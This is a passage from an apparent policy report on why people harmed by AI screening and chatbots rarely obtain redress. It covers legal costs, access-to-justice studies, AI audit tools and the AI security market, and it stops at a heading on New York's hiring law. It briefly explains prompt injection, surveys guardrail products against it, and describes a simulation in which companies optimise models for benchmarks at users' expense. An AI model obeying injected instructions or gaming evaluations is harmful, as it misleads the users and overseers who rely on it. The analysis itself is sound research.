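**An arbitration clause** sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and many forbid people to combine their claims. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that companies can enforce these bans even where state law would strike them down. If arbitration is simpler than court and takes only 10 hours, a lawyer still costs $3,000 for a claim worth $1,200, and most people give up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found that consumers in six consumer-finance markets took only about 25 claims a year of $1,000 or less to the main arbitration body. Class settlements in consumer finance made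 roughly 32 million people a year eligible for relief.

Lawyers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. Companies often agree to pay most of the arbitration fees, partly so that courts will enforce the clause. If the fee is $3,000 a case, 5,000 applicants who file together cost the company $15 million in fees before any hearing, as much as the claims themselves. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers who had demanded it. Companies have since rewritten many clauses so that arbitrators hear such cases in batches.

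An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. A rental applicant who accepted the terms of a landlord's website may have given up the right to join a class action against the landlord. The company that scored the applicant may have no contract with them, which makes it harder for the company to insist on arbitration.

A $200 AI service might prepare the papers for a small-claims court, where the applicant speaks without a lawyer. If the chance of winning stays at 40%, the applicant would gain an average of $1,000 after the fee. The service pays for itself if the chance of winning is above 7%. If the applicant also spends 20 hours on the case, valued at $20 an hour, the break-even chance rises to 20%.

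A claim against a screening company may be harder to prove than the ordinary disputes assumed so far. The applicant may have to show that the score was wrong and that it led to the rejection, rather than a low income or a better-qualified rival. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to test the model for one applicant and $200,000 to test it for all 5,000, which is $40 per claim.

| Route | Who has to find it worthwhile | Expected gain or loss | The same, with an expert on the AI system |
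|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer paid by the hour | The applicant | −$4,800 | −$24,800 |
| One-third contingency fee | The lawyer | −$5,600 | −$25,600 |
| Class action for 5,000 people | The lawyers | +$500,000 | +$300,000 |
| Individual arbitration with a lawyer | The applicant | −$1,800 | −$21,800 |
| $200 AI service | The applicant | +$1,000 | −$19,000 |

The AI service makes ordinary claims worth bringing, but not claims that depend on how a model works. It could perhaps do the expert's analysis cheaply too, but it would need the model and other applicants' records. The companies hold these, and small-claims courts usually offer little power to demand them. Cheap help therefore suits harms that people can prove with their own documents, such as a screening report that lists a stranger's eviction or a chatbot message refusing a voucher.

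### Why the lawyer costs $300 an hour

The example takes the price of legal work as given. Hadfield (2000), in *The Price of Law*, asks why it is so high. The usual answers are greedy lawyers, expensive training and a state-granted monopoly. Each explains something, she writes, but raises more questions than it answers. Expensive training, for instance, leaves open why law is so complicated that the training costs so much.

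Her own explanation starts with complexity. Clients cannot judge how much legal work they need, and often cannot judge it afterwards either, because a lost case may reflect a poor lawyer or a weak case. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Competition does little to hold down prices when buyers cannot compare what they are getting. A lawsuit is also a contest, so each client needs a better lawyer than the opponent has, which gives both sides a reason to keep spending. A client who has already paid for months of work cannot easily start again with someone cheaper.

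The rules on who may practise law limit the supply of lawyers and make individuals compete with companies for them. A lawyer who can earn $300 an hour from a property company has no financial reason to charge a tenant $50. Companies can pay more because they have more at stake and can draw on the pooled money of many investors. In Hadfield's account, the market therefore draws lawyers toward commercial disputes and away from those of individuals.

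Gilles and Friedman describe the same market in a review of a book by the legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith. They add that as arbitration spreads, even judges' services are for sale. Wilmot-Smith proposes equalising access to lawyers, much as some countries do with access to doctors. In later work, Hadfield has argued for letting people and companies other than law firms sell legal help, which is closer to what AI services offer.

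AI can directly lower the price of legal work, but buyers of an AI legal service still have to take its quality on trust. A tenant may not discover that a confidently worded court filing is wrong until the judge rejects it. The Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" but, according to the Commission, had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in 2025.

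### People who go to court once

Marc Galanter, a legal scholar, argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that the landlord would still have an advantage even if the applicant found a free lawyer as good as the landlord's. His *Afterword* describes one-shotters as parties who use the courts only occasionally, and repeat players as parties engaged in many similar cases over time. A person injured in a car crash is typically a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player.

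Repeat players can prepare for a dispute before it arises, because they write the lease or the terms of service and decide which records to keep. They know the court's staff and spread the cost of expertise over many cases. They can also risk losing some cases, whereas an applicant with one claim may have to accept a poor offer rather than risk getting nothing.

Galanter's most important point is that repeat players can shape the rules themselves by settling the cases they might lose and fighting the ones they expect to win. Say there is a 1% chance that losing to one applicant would lead the other 5,000 to claim as well. Losing the $3,000 case would then cost the landlord an additional $150,000 on average. If spending $50,000 on lawyers cuts the chance of losing from 40% to 5%, it saves about $53,600 on average, so the landlord spends it. Paying the applicant $3,000 in exchange for confidentiality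 is cheaper still. Over time, the published decisions favour repeat players, and the next applicant learns nothing from the cases that settled.

Some repeat players, such as people the police often arrest, are not rich and gain little from being in court regularly. Galanter's proposed remedy is to organise one-shotters into groups, such as tenants' unions, that can act like repeat players. A class action does this for a single dispute.

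*A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on the essay, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why the "haves" do so well in life.

The objection fits AI screening well. A rejection takes effect at once, and nothing further happens unless the applicant starts a case. In an eviction or debt case, by contrast, the landlord or lender has to go to court to get what it wants.

### What people do about legal problems

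The best-known American figures come from *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (Legal Services Corporation, 2022), which is based on a 2021 survey of more than 5,000 adults. About 2,000 of them had household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty line, roughly $34,700 for a family of four. Among low-income households, 74% had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year, and 39% had faced five or more. The most common problems involved consumer issues, health care, housing and income support.

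Low-income people sought legal help for 25% of the problems that substantially affected their lives. They got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of all such problems. These figures suggest that people got enough help for about a third of the problems they sought help with. Most of the problems that went without enough help were ones for which people never sought it.

Cost explains part of this. Of the people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% mentioned cost. But the Legal Services Corporation also found that people thought a lawyer could not have helped with 44% to 47% of problems, depending on income group. Even people with incomes at least four times the poverty line sought help for only 32% of their substantial problems and got too little help or none for 78%. The 78% figure is based on only 320 problems, but it suggests that money alone would not close most of the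 gap.

If more people asked for legal help, they would also face a shortage of it. Legal aid organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation recorded every request they received during four weeks in October 2021. From these records, the corporation estimates that low-income people bring the organisations 1.9 million eligible problems a year, and that the organisations turn away 49% of them. The corporation still used the 92% and 49% figures in 2026 in *LSC says $2 billion needed*, a request to Congress for $2.14 billion. The White House proposed ending the corporation's grants for legal services.

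The corporation has an obvious interest in a large number. The 92% figure is also easy to misread, because it includes problems that people solved themselves and problems in which they had no good legal case. The rise from 86% in Legal Services Corporation's *2017 Justice Gap Report* (2017) is hard to read as a trend, because a third of low-income Americans in the later survey had a problem linked to the pandemic. A newer poll, Equal Justice Works' *Survey Summary Report* (2026), asked 1,613 Americans about their attitudes to and experiences of the justice system, so it does not replace a count of legal problems.

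Surveys elsewhere find similar behaviour. For *Global Insights on Access to Justice* (2019), the World Justice Project polled more than 100,000 people in 101 countries. About half had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, and 29% of those had sought any advice. In England and Wales, a survey of more than 28,000 adults for the Legal Services Board and the Law Society, published in 2020, found that roughly three in ten people with a contentious legal problem had an unmet need. This is lower than 92% partly because the British researchers did not automatically count a need as unmet when someone had managed without a lawyer.

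None of these surveys can measure how often AI systems harm people. The sociologists William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat wrote in 1980 that before a dispute can begin, a person has to notice an injury, blame someone for it and then ask for a remedy. A survey can pick up people who noticed an injury and went no further, but it misses an applicant who was rejected and suspected nothing. People who report trouble finding housing usually don't know whether a model was involved.

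### What lawyers change

If people with lawyers win more often, the lawyers may be the reason, or legal aid offices may have chosen the stronger cases. A randomised trial can separate these explanations. Most such trials in housing study tenants facing eviction, who are defending against a claim, so they are only indirect evidence about people who would have to start one.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, ran a randomized trial with a legal aid office north of Boston. Every tenant first got either instruction on the eviction process, including help with court forms, or a meeting with a lawyer. The researchers then randomly assigned 85 cases to an offer of full representation and 99 to limited help, in which a lawyer assisted with negotiation and mediation on the day of the hearing but did not argue in court. The first group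 received an average of about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the second about 1.7 hours.

The extra 10.7 hours would cost $3,210 at $300 an hour. They made no statistically significant difference to whether tenants kept their homes, how much money changed hands or any other important outcome. With 184 cases, the trial could detect only large effects. It also compared two kinds of help, so it does not show that lawyers are useless.

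The same researchers got a very different result in a nearby District Court. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) found that about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered only limited help. In an earlier Manhattan trial (Seron and colleagues, 2001), courts entered judgment against 22% of tenants who had a lawyer and 51% of those who did not. The gap was smaller between tenants randomly chosen to be offered a lawyer and the rest, about 32% compared with 52%, because some who were offered a lawyer never got one and some of the others found their own.

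Differences between the courts may explain why full representation helped in one and not the other. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* notes that housing specialists in the Housing Court led mediation forcefully and that judges encouraged settlement, which left lawyers less room to affect the result. The limited programme there may also have been unusually good. Of the 137 litigated cases, only seven had a hearing with evidence. Greiner and colleagues cite two older experiments involving young people accused of offences. In one court, the offer of a lawyer cut the rate of delinquency findings from 56% to 40%. The offer had no discernible effect in the other court, which was more informal and where the judge dominated proceedings.

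A lawyer may also need something to bargain with. In the podcast episode *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (Proof Over Precedent, 2026), the economists Aviv Caspi and Charlie Rafkin discuss their randomised trial of eviction lawyers. A government emergency housing fund expired during the trial, which helped them study when lawyers make a difference.

### What cheaper help changes

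Software is far cheaper than 12 hours of a lawyer's time, but people have to use it. An Arizona study gave tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defences, sign up for reminders and fill in court forms automatically. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, the link did not improve attendance or case outcomes. Hispanic tenants became more likely to face an order returning the home to the landlord, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to see the landlord drop the case. The result suits the coalition's campaign for a right to a lawyer, but the study's researchers noted that it matched earlier studies of letters and texts to people in court.

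Researchers in Los Angeles are testing whether better contact with tenants helps them take part in their eviction cases. Stanford University (2026) describes a randomised trial that combines redesigned paper notices, text reminders and free remote access to court documents. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered what is probably the same trial, in the same court system. They plan to measure how many tenants respond to the lawsuit, lose by default, find a lawyer or face an eviction order. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

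Researchers have mostly tested generative AI with professionals. In 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim published the first field study of it in legal aid, in which 91 legal aid workers used paid AI tools for up to two months. About 90% said the tools made them more productive. Participants randomly assigned extra support, such as office hours and examples, reported better results. But the study had no group without AI and didn't track whether clients won more often. The models dated from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

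The software firm Nava reports that 125 benefits caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions in a randomised trial of AI-generated responses from a chatbot it built. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* puts the average improvement in accuracy at 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. Better answers could help claimants get the benefits they are due, but the trial did not follow real claimants. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use of the chatbot tended to decline over time. On December 2, 2026, the Legal Services Corporation and Microsoft announced a one-year pilot of Microsoft's Copilot at seven legal aid organisations.

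No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI help to people without lawyers and followed their cases to the end. Court records offer weaker evidence. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people who represented themselves had long been about 11% but rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, as one would expect if AI were drafting them.

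In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, and looked for signs of AI in the complaints. After adjusting for how often the method flagged complaints written before generative AI, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of the later ones showed AI-like drafting. The sample excluded standard court forms and covered only some types of case. The flagged complaints contained more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers.

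More people are representing themselves in court, but they are not winning a larger share of cases. According to Shah and Levy's figures, reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% after it, while settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. Self-represented people won fewer than 1% of cases in both periods. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *Artificial Access to Justice* that complaints flagged as AI-drafted ended earlier and were more likely to be dismissed.

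Even if the success rate stays the same, more people can get something when more people file. Take 100 federal cases before AI, 11 of them self-represented, and suppose the number of cases with lawyers stays at 89. If self-represented cases rise to 16.8% of the total, there are about 18 of them. Settlements among them then go from about two to about four, and dismissals from about seven to eleven. These figures don't show whether that is progress, because they leave out how much the settlements paid and what the dismissed cases cost the people who brought them. They also can't prove that AI caused the increase. Many of the complaints came from models much weaker than today's.

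Some people who use AI in court do win. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* retells an NBC News report about Lynn White, a tenant who lost an eviction trial and then won on appeal after using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to find possible procedural errors and draft responses. Reporters are more likely to hear from people like White than from those whose AI-drafted appeals failed.

### When both sides have the same AI

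Landlords, lenders and debt collectors can also use AI to prepare lawsuits, and they have far more to prepare. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that fewer than 10% of people sued over debts had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. Where data existed, more than 70% of the cases ended in default judgments, usually because the person sued did not respond.

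An invented example shows how cheaper legal work could affect both sides. A collector owns 10,000 debts, spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each lawsuit costs it $400. It wins and collects in 90% of cases where the debtor doesn't respond, and in 40% where the debtor does. If 30% of debtors respond, it collects in 75% of cases overall, so it sues over every debt above $533. AI for debtors raises the response rate to 50%, which cuts the collector's success rate to 65%, while AI for the collector cuts the cost of a lawsuit to $150.

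| Who uses AI | Smallest debt worth suing over | Lawsuits | Debtors who lose and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $533 | 7,333 | 5,500 |
| Debtors only | $615 | 6,923 | 4,500 |
| Collector only | $200 | 9,000 | 6,750 |
| Both | $231 | 8,846 | 5,750 |

When both sides use AI, each debtor the collector sues has a better chance than before, but 250 more debtors lose because the collector now sues over smaller debts. If 70% of debtors responded, the collector would succeed in 55% of cases and about 4,750 debtors would lose, which is fewer than before. Many of the debtors in each row do owe the money, so fewer losses don't always mean a fairer result. But the example shows that the number of people who use AI help matters as much as its quality, and the Arizona website suggests that this number is hard to raise.

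When people do bring claims, the other side can use AI too. The landlord in the $3,000 case can use it to answer each complaint for a few dollars, which removes some of the pressure to settle. The landlord also keeps the advantages Galanter described, since a better drafting tool does not give an applicant the landlord's records or a say in the terms of the lease. If both sides' filings improve equally and the judge compares them, the applicant's chances may hardly change.

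Even so, the applicant may gain more from AI than the landlord, who already had a lawyer. Without AI, the applicant would usually have done nothing, whereas a claim with a 10% chance of success is worth $300 before costs. If 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants filed such claims, the landlord's expected payments would rise from zero to $300,000, plus the cost of responding.

An AI service with thousands of tenants as customers could also become a repeat player. If 400 of them received the same mistaken eviction record from one screening company, the service could spot the pattern, which no single tenant could see, and pass it to class-action lawyers. It would need the tenants' permission to combine their records, and its business could not depend on selling services to the screening company.

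## What the tools do: inventories, market data and interviews

Few people harmed by AI systems bring claims, so deployers have little financial reason to buy tools like Tool A, which finds and corrects wrongful rejections. If that reasoning is right, the market should offer many tools that test or document an AI system and few that help someone get a decision changed. We can check this against researchers' counts of the tools, auditors' accounts of what companies do with audit findings, and sellers' advertisements of what their products look for.

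### An inventory of 390 tools

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) lists 390 tools that people use, or could use, to audit AI systems. It defines tools broadly, to include checklists, statements of principle and databases as well as software. It sorts the tools into seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | What the tools are for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
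| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | Choosing the principles or rules to audit against | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company's help | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
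| Performance analysis | Measuring or explaining what a model does | 116 | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | Campaigning or taking action over a harm | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

These counts come from the text of the 2024 paper and add up to 412, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage. A table in the same paper gives slightly different counts.

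Standards and performance analysis have 300 entries combined, compared with 58 for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy. A landlord who wants to assess a screening model can choose from 41 checklists and other self-assessments, while a rejected applicant who wants to contest a score has 13 advocacy tools, most made for other problems. Only six of the 184 standards tools are methods for setting standards with affected people.

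The true imbalance is probably larger than the one Ojewale and colleagues found, because they searched hardest for the kinds of tool they had found fewest of, including harms discovery. They began in August 2022 with 148 tools mentioned in research papers, news articles, government reports and similar sources. By running keyword searches and following links, they added 181 tools by October 2022 and another 61 by September 2023.

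The sample also consists mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations. It covers only publicly listed or advertised tools, which leaves out much of what companies build for themselves, and it predates most of today's guardrail products. The count also doesn't measure how much each tool is used, so one popular incident database may matter more than fifty checklists.

The inventory also doesn't show what deployers pay for. About 78% of the tools are free and open-source. The largest group is 75 statements of principle and similar documents. Nonprofits, governments and universities wrote most of them, so fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain that group. The performance-analysis tools are closer to a commercial market, because large companies built many of the most popular ones and 30% are proprietary.

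A later workshop abstract from the same project, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, reports the same gaps among more than 400 tools. It relies on the same interviews, so it updates the earlier findings but doesn't independently confirm them. It also adds an experiment in which language models performed unevenly across six languages. A tenant who writes to a chatbot in a language other than English may therefore get worse answers than an English-only evaluation would suggest.

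### What happens to an auditor's findings

Ojewale and colleagues also held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools at technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and nonprofits. Many said their main problems were getting data and bringing about change once they had results, rather than evaluation software.

Auditors outside a company depend on its cooperation. One auditor from a civil-society group said companies usually let in "the people who are willing to say nice things". Companies built three-quarters of the tools that give controlled access to models and data. Auditors reported that the companies often left out details such as how they had sampled the data. Some interviewees said companies had blocked publication of an audit or narrowed its scope.

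Alternatively, auditors can collect evidence from outside by writing programs that copy public web pages or by asking volunteers to share what a platform shows them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising this way. American auditors also worry that breaking a website's terms of service could get them prosecuted under an anti-hacking law. One journalist still preferred outside evidence, because an AI system affects people's lives through its outputs. Collecting evidence from outside suits a leasing chatbot but not a screening score.

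*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) asked auditors what happens after they report a problem. The study surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and interviewed leaders in the field. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the audited company to address problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before the system went into use. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make. The survey doesn't show how important those changes were, or whether the companies made others.

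The researchers also asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Seven linked to some documentation and four to audit results, although 82% of all respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure. Several auditors mentioned confidentiality agreements. These numbers probably understate how many auditors publish, because the survey was anonymous and a link can identify the person who sends it.

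People affected by the systems played a small part in the audits. Nineteen of 46 auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two supplied documents that showed such involvement. About half of the auditors checked whether people had a good way to report harm or appeal a decision, while more than three-quarters checked accuracy or fairness on sample data.

The interviews contain some of the most direct evidence that legal risk affects testing. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said company lawyers would block internal audits because avoiding liability meant "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". Two other interviewees described companies that preferred not to look for problems. Burnat and Davidson's model does not include this behaviour.

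The law can also determine whom a test covers. The chief science officer of pymetrics, which sold software for screening job candidates, said that clients were "not legally required" to check for discrimination against very small protected groups, and that small samples made such checks difficult anyway. Most auditors said they looked at some groups beyond those the law protects, but age, race and sex were the only protected categories that more than half reported considering.

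This survey is more than four years old, and its respondents were mostly American or European. Access was still a problem in 2025, when the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* found that audited firms may withhold information because of commercial confidentiality, because they put delivering the product first, or because they don't know what risks their systems pose.

### Documents that outsiders can read

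Companies publish some information about their models, such as model cards, which are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers built it and how well it performs. Such documents could help outsiders notice a problem without an audit.

*Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) tested that idea with 19 people who work on AI regulation or for civil-society organisations. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, each participant described what an ideal document would contain, then read a real one from Google, Microsoft or Meta and commented aloud.

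The participants thought the documents were worth having but described four barriers to using them for oversight:

- The documents put the needs of affected people second. They gave accuracy figures and details of the training data, whereas participants wanted to know how customers would use the model. "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better," one said.
- Companies could publish documents about their safest models and keep quiet about the risky ones.
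- Publishing a flaw does not fix it. One participant read a long list of limitations for a product that detects emotion in text and wondered why the company was selling it at all.
- Some documents seemed to shift responsibility from the company to whoever used the model.

Participants also described a conflict between candour and liability. If a company writes down a harmful use of its model, a claimant can later argue that the company knew about it. Two participants thought this discouraged companies from recording information that would help people protect themselves. A law that rewards documentation without protecting or requiring candour could therefore lead companies to produce more documents but include less useful information in them.

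These are opinions from a small and mostly American group, and the study did not measure whether any document had prevented harm. Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to join a company-funded study. The researchers suspect that their sample was friendlier to the industry than average, which would make the criticism more persuasive.

### What companies sell, and to whom

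Official figures on the size of the market are rare. The UK government counts 524 firms that supply AI assurance, its term for services that measure and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, and estimates that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that 84 of these firms are specialists and account for about £360 million of the total.

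The government thinks the UK's AI assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the consultancy Frontier Economics says its work for the government was to estimate the market's size and find ways to help it grow. Neither the market's total size nor the forecast shows how much assurance work concerns harm to affected people.

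The government says the quality of the tools is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The report examined tools that governments use, so the percentage should not be applied to commercial products.

Buyers have several motives besides avoiding lawsuits. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, attributes demand to the spread of AI and the need to meet standards of good governance. The trade association techUK says in *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* that defence buyers want AI that works, fear serious errors and need to check vendors' claims. A deployer that tests a product because it distrusts the vendor may well find errors that would have hurt someone else.

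Cybersecurity companies have become major buyers of firms that sell AI safety tools. In September 2025, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, which sells guardrails, for a reported $260 million (CRN, *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea*, 2025). Last month it announced plans to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes such purchases of specialist AI firms as a theme of the year.

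HiddenLayer, which protects companies' AI systems while they run, raised $100 million in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). A month earlier, the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance features for business customers (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*).

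The descriptions of these products answer three of the four questions from the opening section. The table adds Cloudflare's guardrail from the letting-office example.

| Product | Who pays | What it looks for | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | Companies that build AI agents | Malicious code, leaks of training data, hostile prompts, harmful output | Developers |
| Dreadnode | Companies that run AI agents | Weaknesses exposed by simulated cyberattacks | Administrators |
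| Falcon Guardian (CrowdStrike) | Companies that run AI agents | Agents that fail cybersecurity standards | Administrators, who can shut an agent down |
| Pangea | Companies that build or use AI | Hostile prompts, misuse of agents, data leaks, unwanted topics | Security teams |
| Cloudflare's guardrail | Companies that run chatbots | Hazardous content in the categories the customer picks | The customer, in its logs |

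An AI agent here is a system that carries out tasks, such as writing code or sending messages, with some independence. Many of the products guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system reads. CrowdStrike promises businesses guardrails against prompt injection and against agents that use software tools without permission.

Vendors market these tools to deployers. According to Enterprise AI World's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI Development and Usage*, Pangea's product gives companies control over what users discuss with chatbots and helps them release AI features faster. CrowdStrike's chief executive said it would let customers "scale AI without risk", as quoted in FinTech Global's *CrowdStrike buys Pangea to secure enterprise AI lifecycle*. Another product, described by Gillin (2026) in *ZeroDrift launches service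 to check agent-generated messages against company policies*, checks messages against the deploying company's own rules.

None of the five descriptions mentions a way for an affected person to see the findings or use them to contest a decision, or any check on whether a decision about a person was correct. The sample is small and leans toward security because the products were chosen from news about security deals and one earlier example. Fiddler may well sell other tests too, since Ojewale and colleagues had listed it under performance analysis, the category that includes fairness testing.

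Still, the table only partly supports the critics' claim. These products do serve deployers, but most of them protect against attackers, data theft and misbehaving software, and lawsuits are only part of the harm these cause. A product that stops a real attack does more than Tool B, which only made a deployer look careful in court.

### Who decides what counts as a good score

Evaluations often compare AI systems on a benchmark, which is a set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Whoever writes the benchmark decides which abilities and harms it measures.

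In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that this power accumulates. A high score brings customers, prestige and trust, but competing for one is expensive, so the rewards go mainly to rich laboratories. The whole field also works on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Smaller laboratories lose out, as do users whom the benchmarks represent poorly. Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary practices can produce injustice even if each seems defensible and nobody intends the result.

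They support the argument with studies of benchmarks. A review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half either used a disputed definition of what they were measuring or didn't define it. Almost half gave no argument or evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several asked disproportionately about men and Western places. Most of the popular ones came from elite Western institutions.

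Their clearest example of a conflict of interest is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created. OpenAI paid for the work and then used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI broke the promise, but the public could not judge the score properly without knowing who had funded the test.

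The argument applies only indirectly to a landlord, who is unlikely to choose a screening model from a public leaderboard. It matters more where benchmark results count as evidence of safety. Branford and Kraft point to the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy. A model can score well on an accuracy benchmark that contains few cases like those of the people it will be used to assess.

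*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Stanford University, simulates how a gap between scores and users' needs might develop. Over 40 rounds, six imaginary AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes scores on up to 13 benchmarks, 51 groups of customers choose a model, and funders, a regulator and the media respond.

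Every model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Leaving out random noise, the main calculation is

benchmark score = sum of (ability × benchmark's weight for it)

customer satisfaction = sum of (ability × customer's weight for it)

The gap is the score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. On average, the simulated benchmarks weight reasoning and coding more heavily than customers do. They weight communication less heavily early in a run and safety less heavily later. The companies learn what raises their scores and invest in it, so some models score better than they serve their users.

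Keeping the test questions secret is a common remedy for this kind of gaming. In the runs where language models played the companies, funders and regulator, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened because the secret tests weighted the abilities slightly differently from the public ones.

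As an invented example, suppose a model is rated 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning, and a medical benchmark weights these at 0.65 and 0.35. The model scores 0.57. If the secret version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the model is no better at medicine. For users whose satisfaction is 0.55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.02 to 0.05.

Dave and colleagues say that the simulation does not predict how any real market behaves. They also built the mismatch between benchmarks and customers into it, so it can show what could follow from such a mismatch but not that one exists. The results also depend on whose needs are counted. When the researchers measured the gap only for customers who cared most about safety, the effect of secrecy reversed on four of the 13 benchmarks. Rejected applicants are not customers, and the simulation gives them no weights,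 so a model could satisfy every simulated customer while treating applicants badly.

### Tools that help people who did not buy them

Some commercial products protect people other than the buyer. Llama Guard, the Meta model in Cloudflare's guardrail, has one category for suicide and self-harm and another for privacy. If it stops a chatbot from describing a method of suicide to someone in crisis, that person is safer, whatever the deployer's motive was. This protection depends on the deployer switching the category on, and it helps more if the person then sees a helpline number instead of an error message.

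Security tools can have the same effect. A landlord's system may hold thousands of applicants' bank statements and identity documents. If an attacker tricked the landlord's chatbot into revealing them, both the applicants and the landlord would suffer. Their interests largely coincide here, because preventing a leak is usually the landlord's cheapest way to avoid its costs.

People can also use many of the tools in Ojewale and colleagues' inventory without a deployer's permission. Para, an app for gig workers, helps drivers avoid bad offers from the algorithms that assign their jobs. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub connects advocates who fight algorithmic cuts to public benefits. Nearly three-quarters of the data-collection tools are open-source, and companies built only 19% of them. Much of this work depends on grants, and interviewees complained that funders seldom pay to maintain a tool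 after launch.

Free software for detecting bias is also available. Ojewale and colleagues counted 27 fairness tools, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which a tenants' group could download. Suppose a landlord approved 300 of 500 applicants without housing vouchers and 30 of 100 applicants with them. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, a difference large enough to justify an investigation. The calculation needs no special software, but it requires a record of all 600 decisions and of who had a voucher, which the landlord and the screening company have. A tenants' group that found 20 rejected voucher holders would still not know how many others the landlord had accepted, and would need a lawsuit, a cooperative landlord or a disclosure law to find out.

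## Audits paid for by the audited: New York's hiring law and a field experiment in India

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain software to publish figures on how often the software selects people of each sex and race. An outside auditor calculates the figures, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

### What Local Law 144 requires

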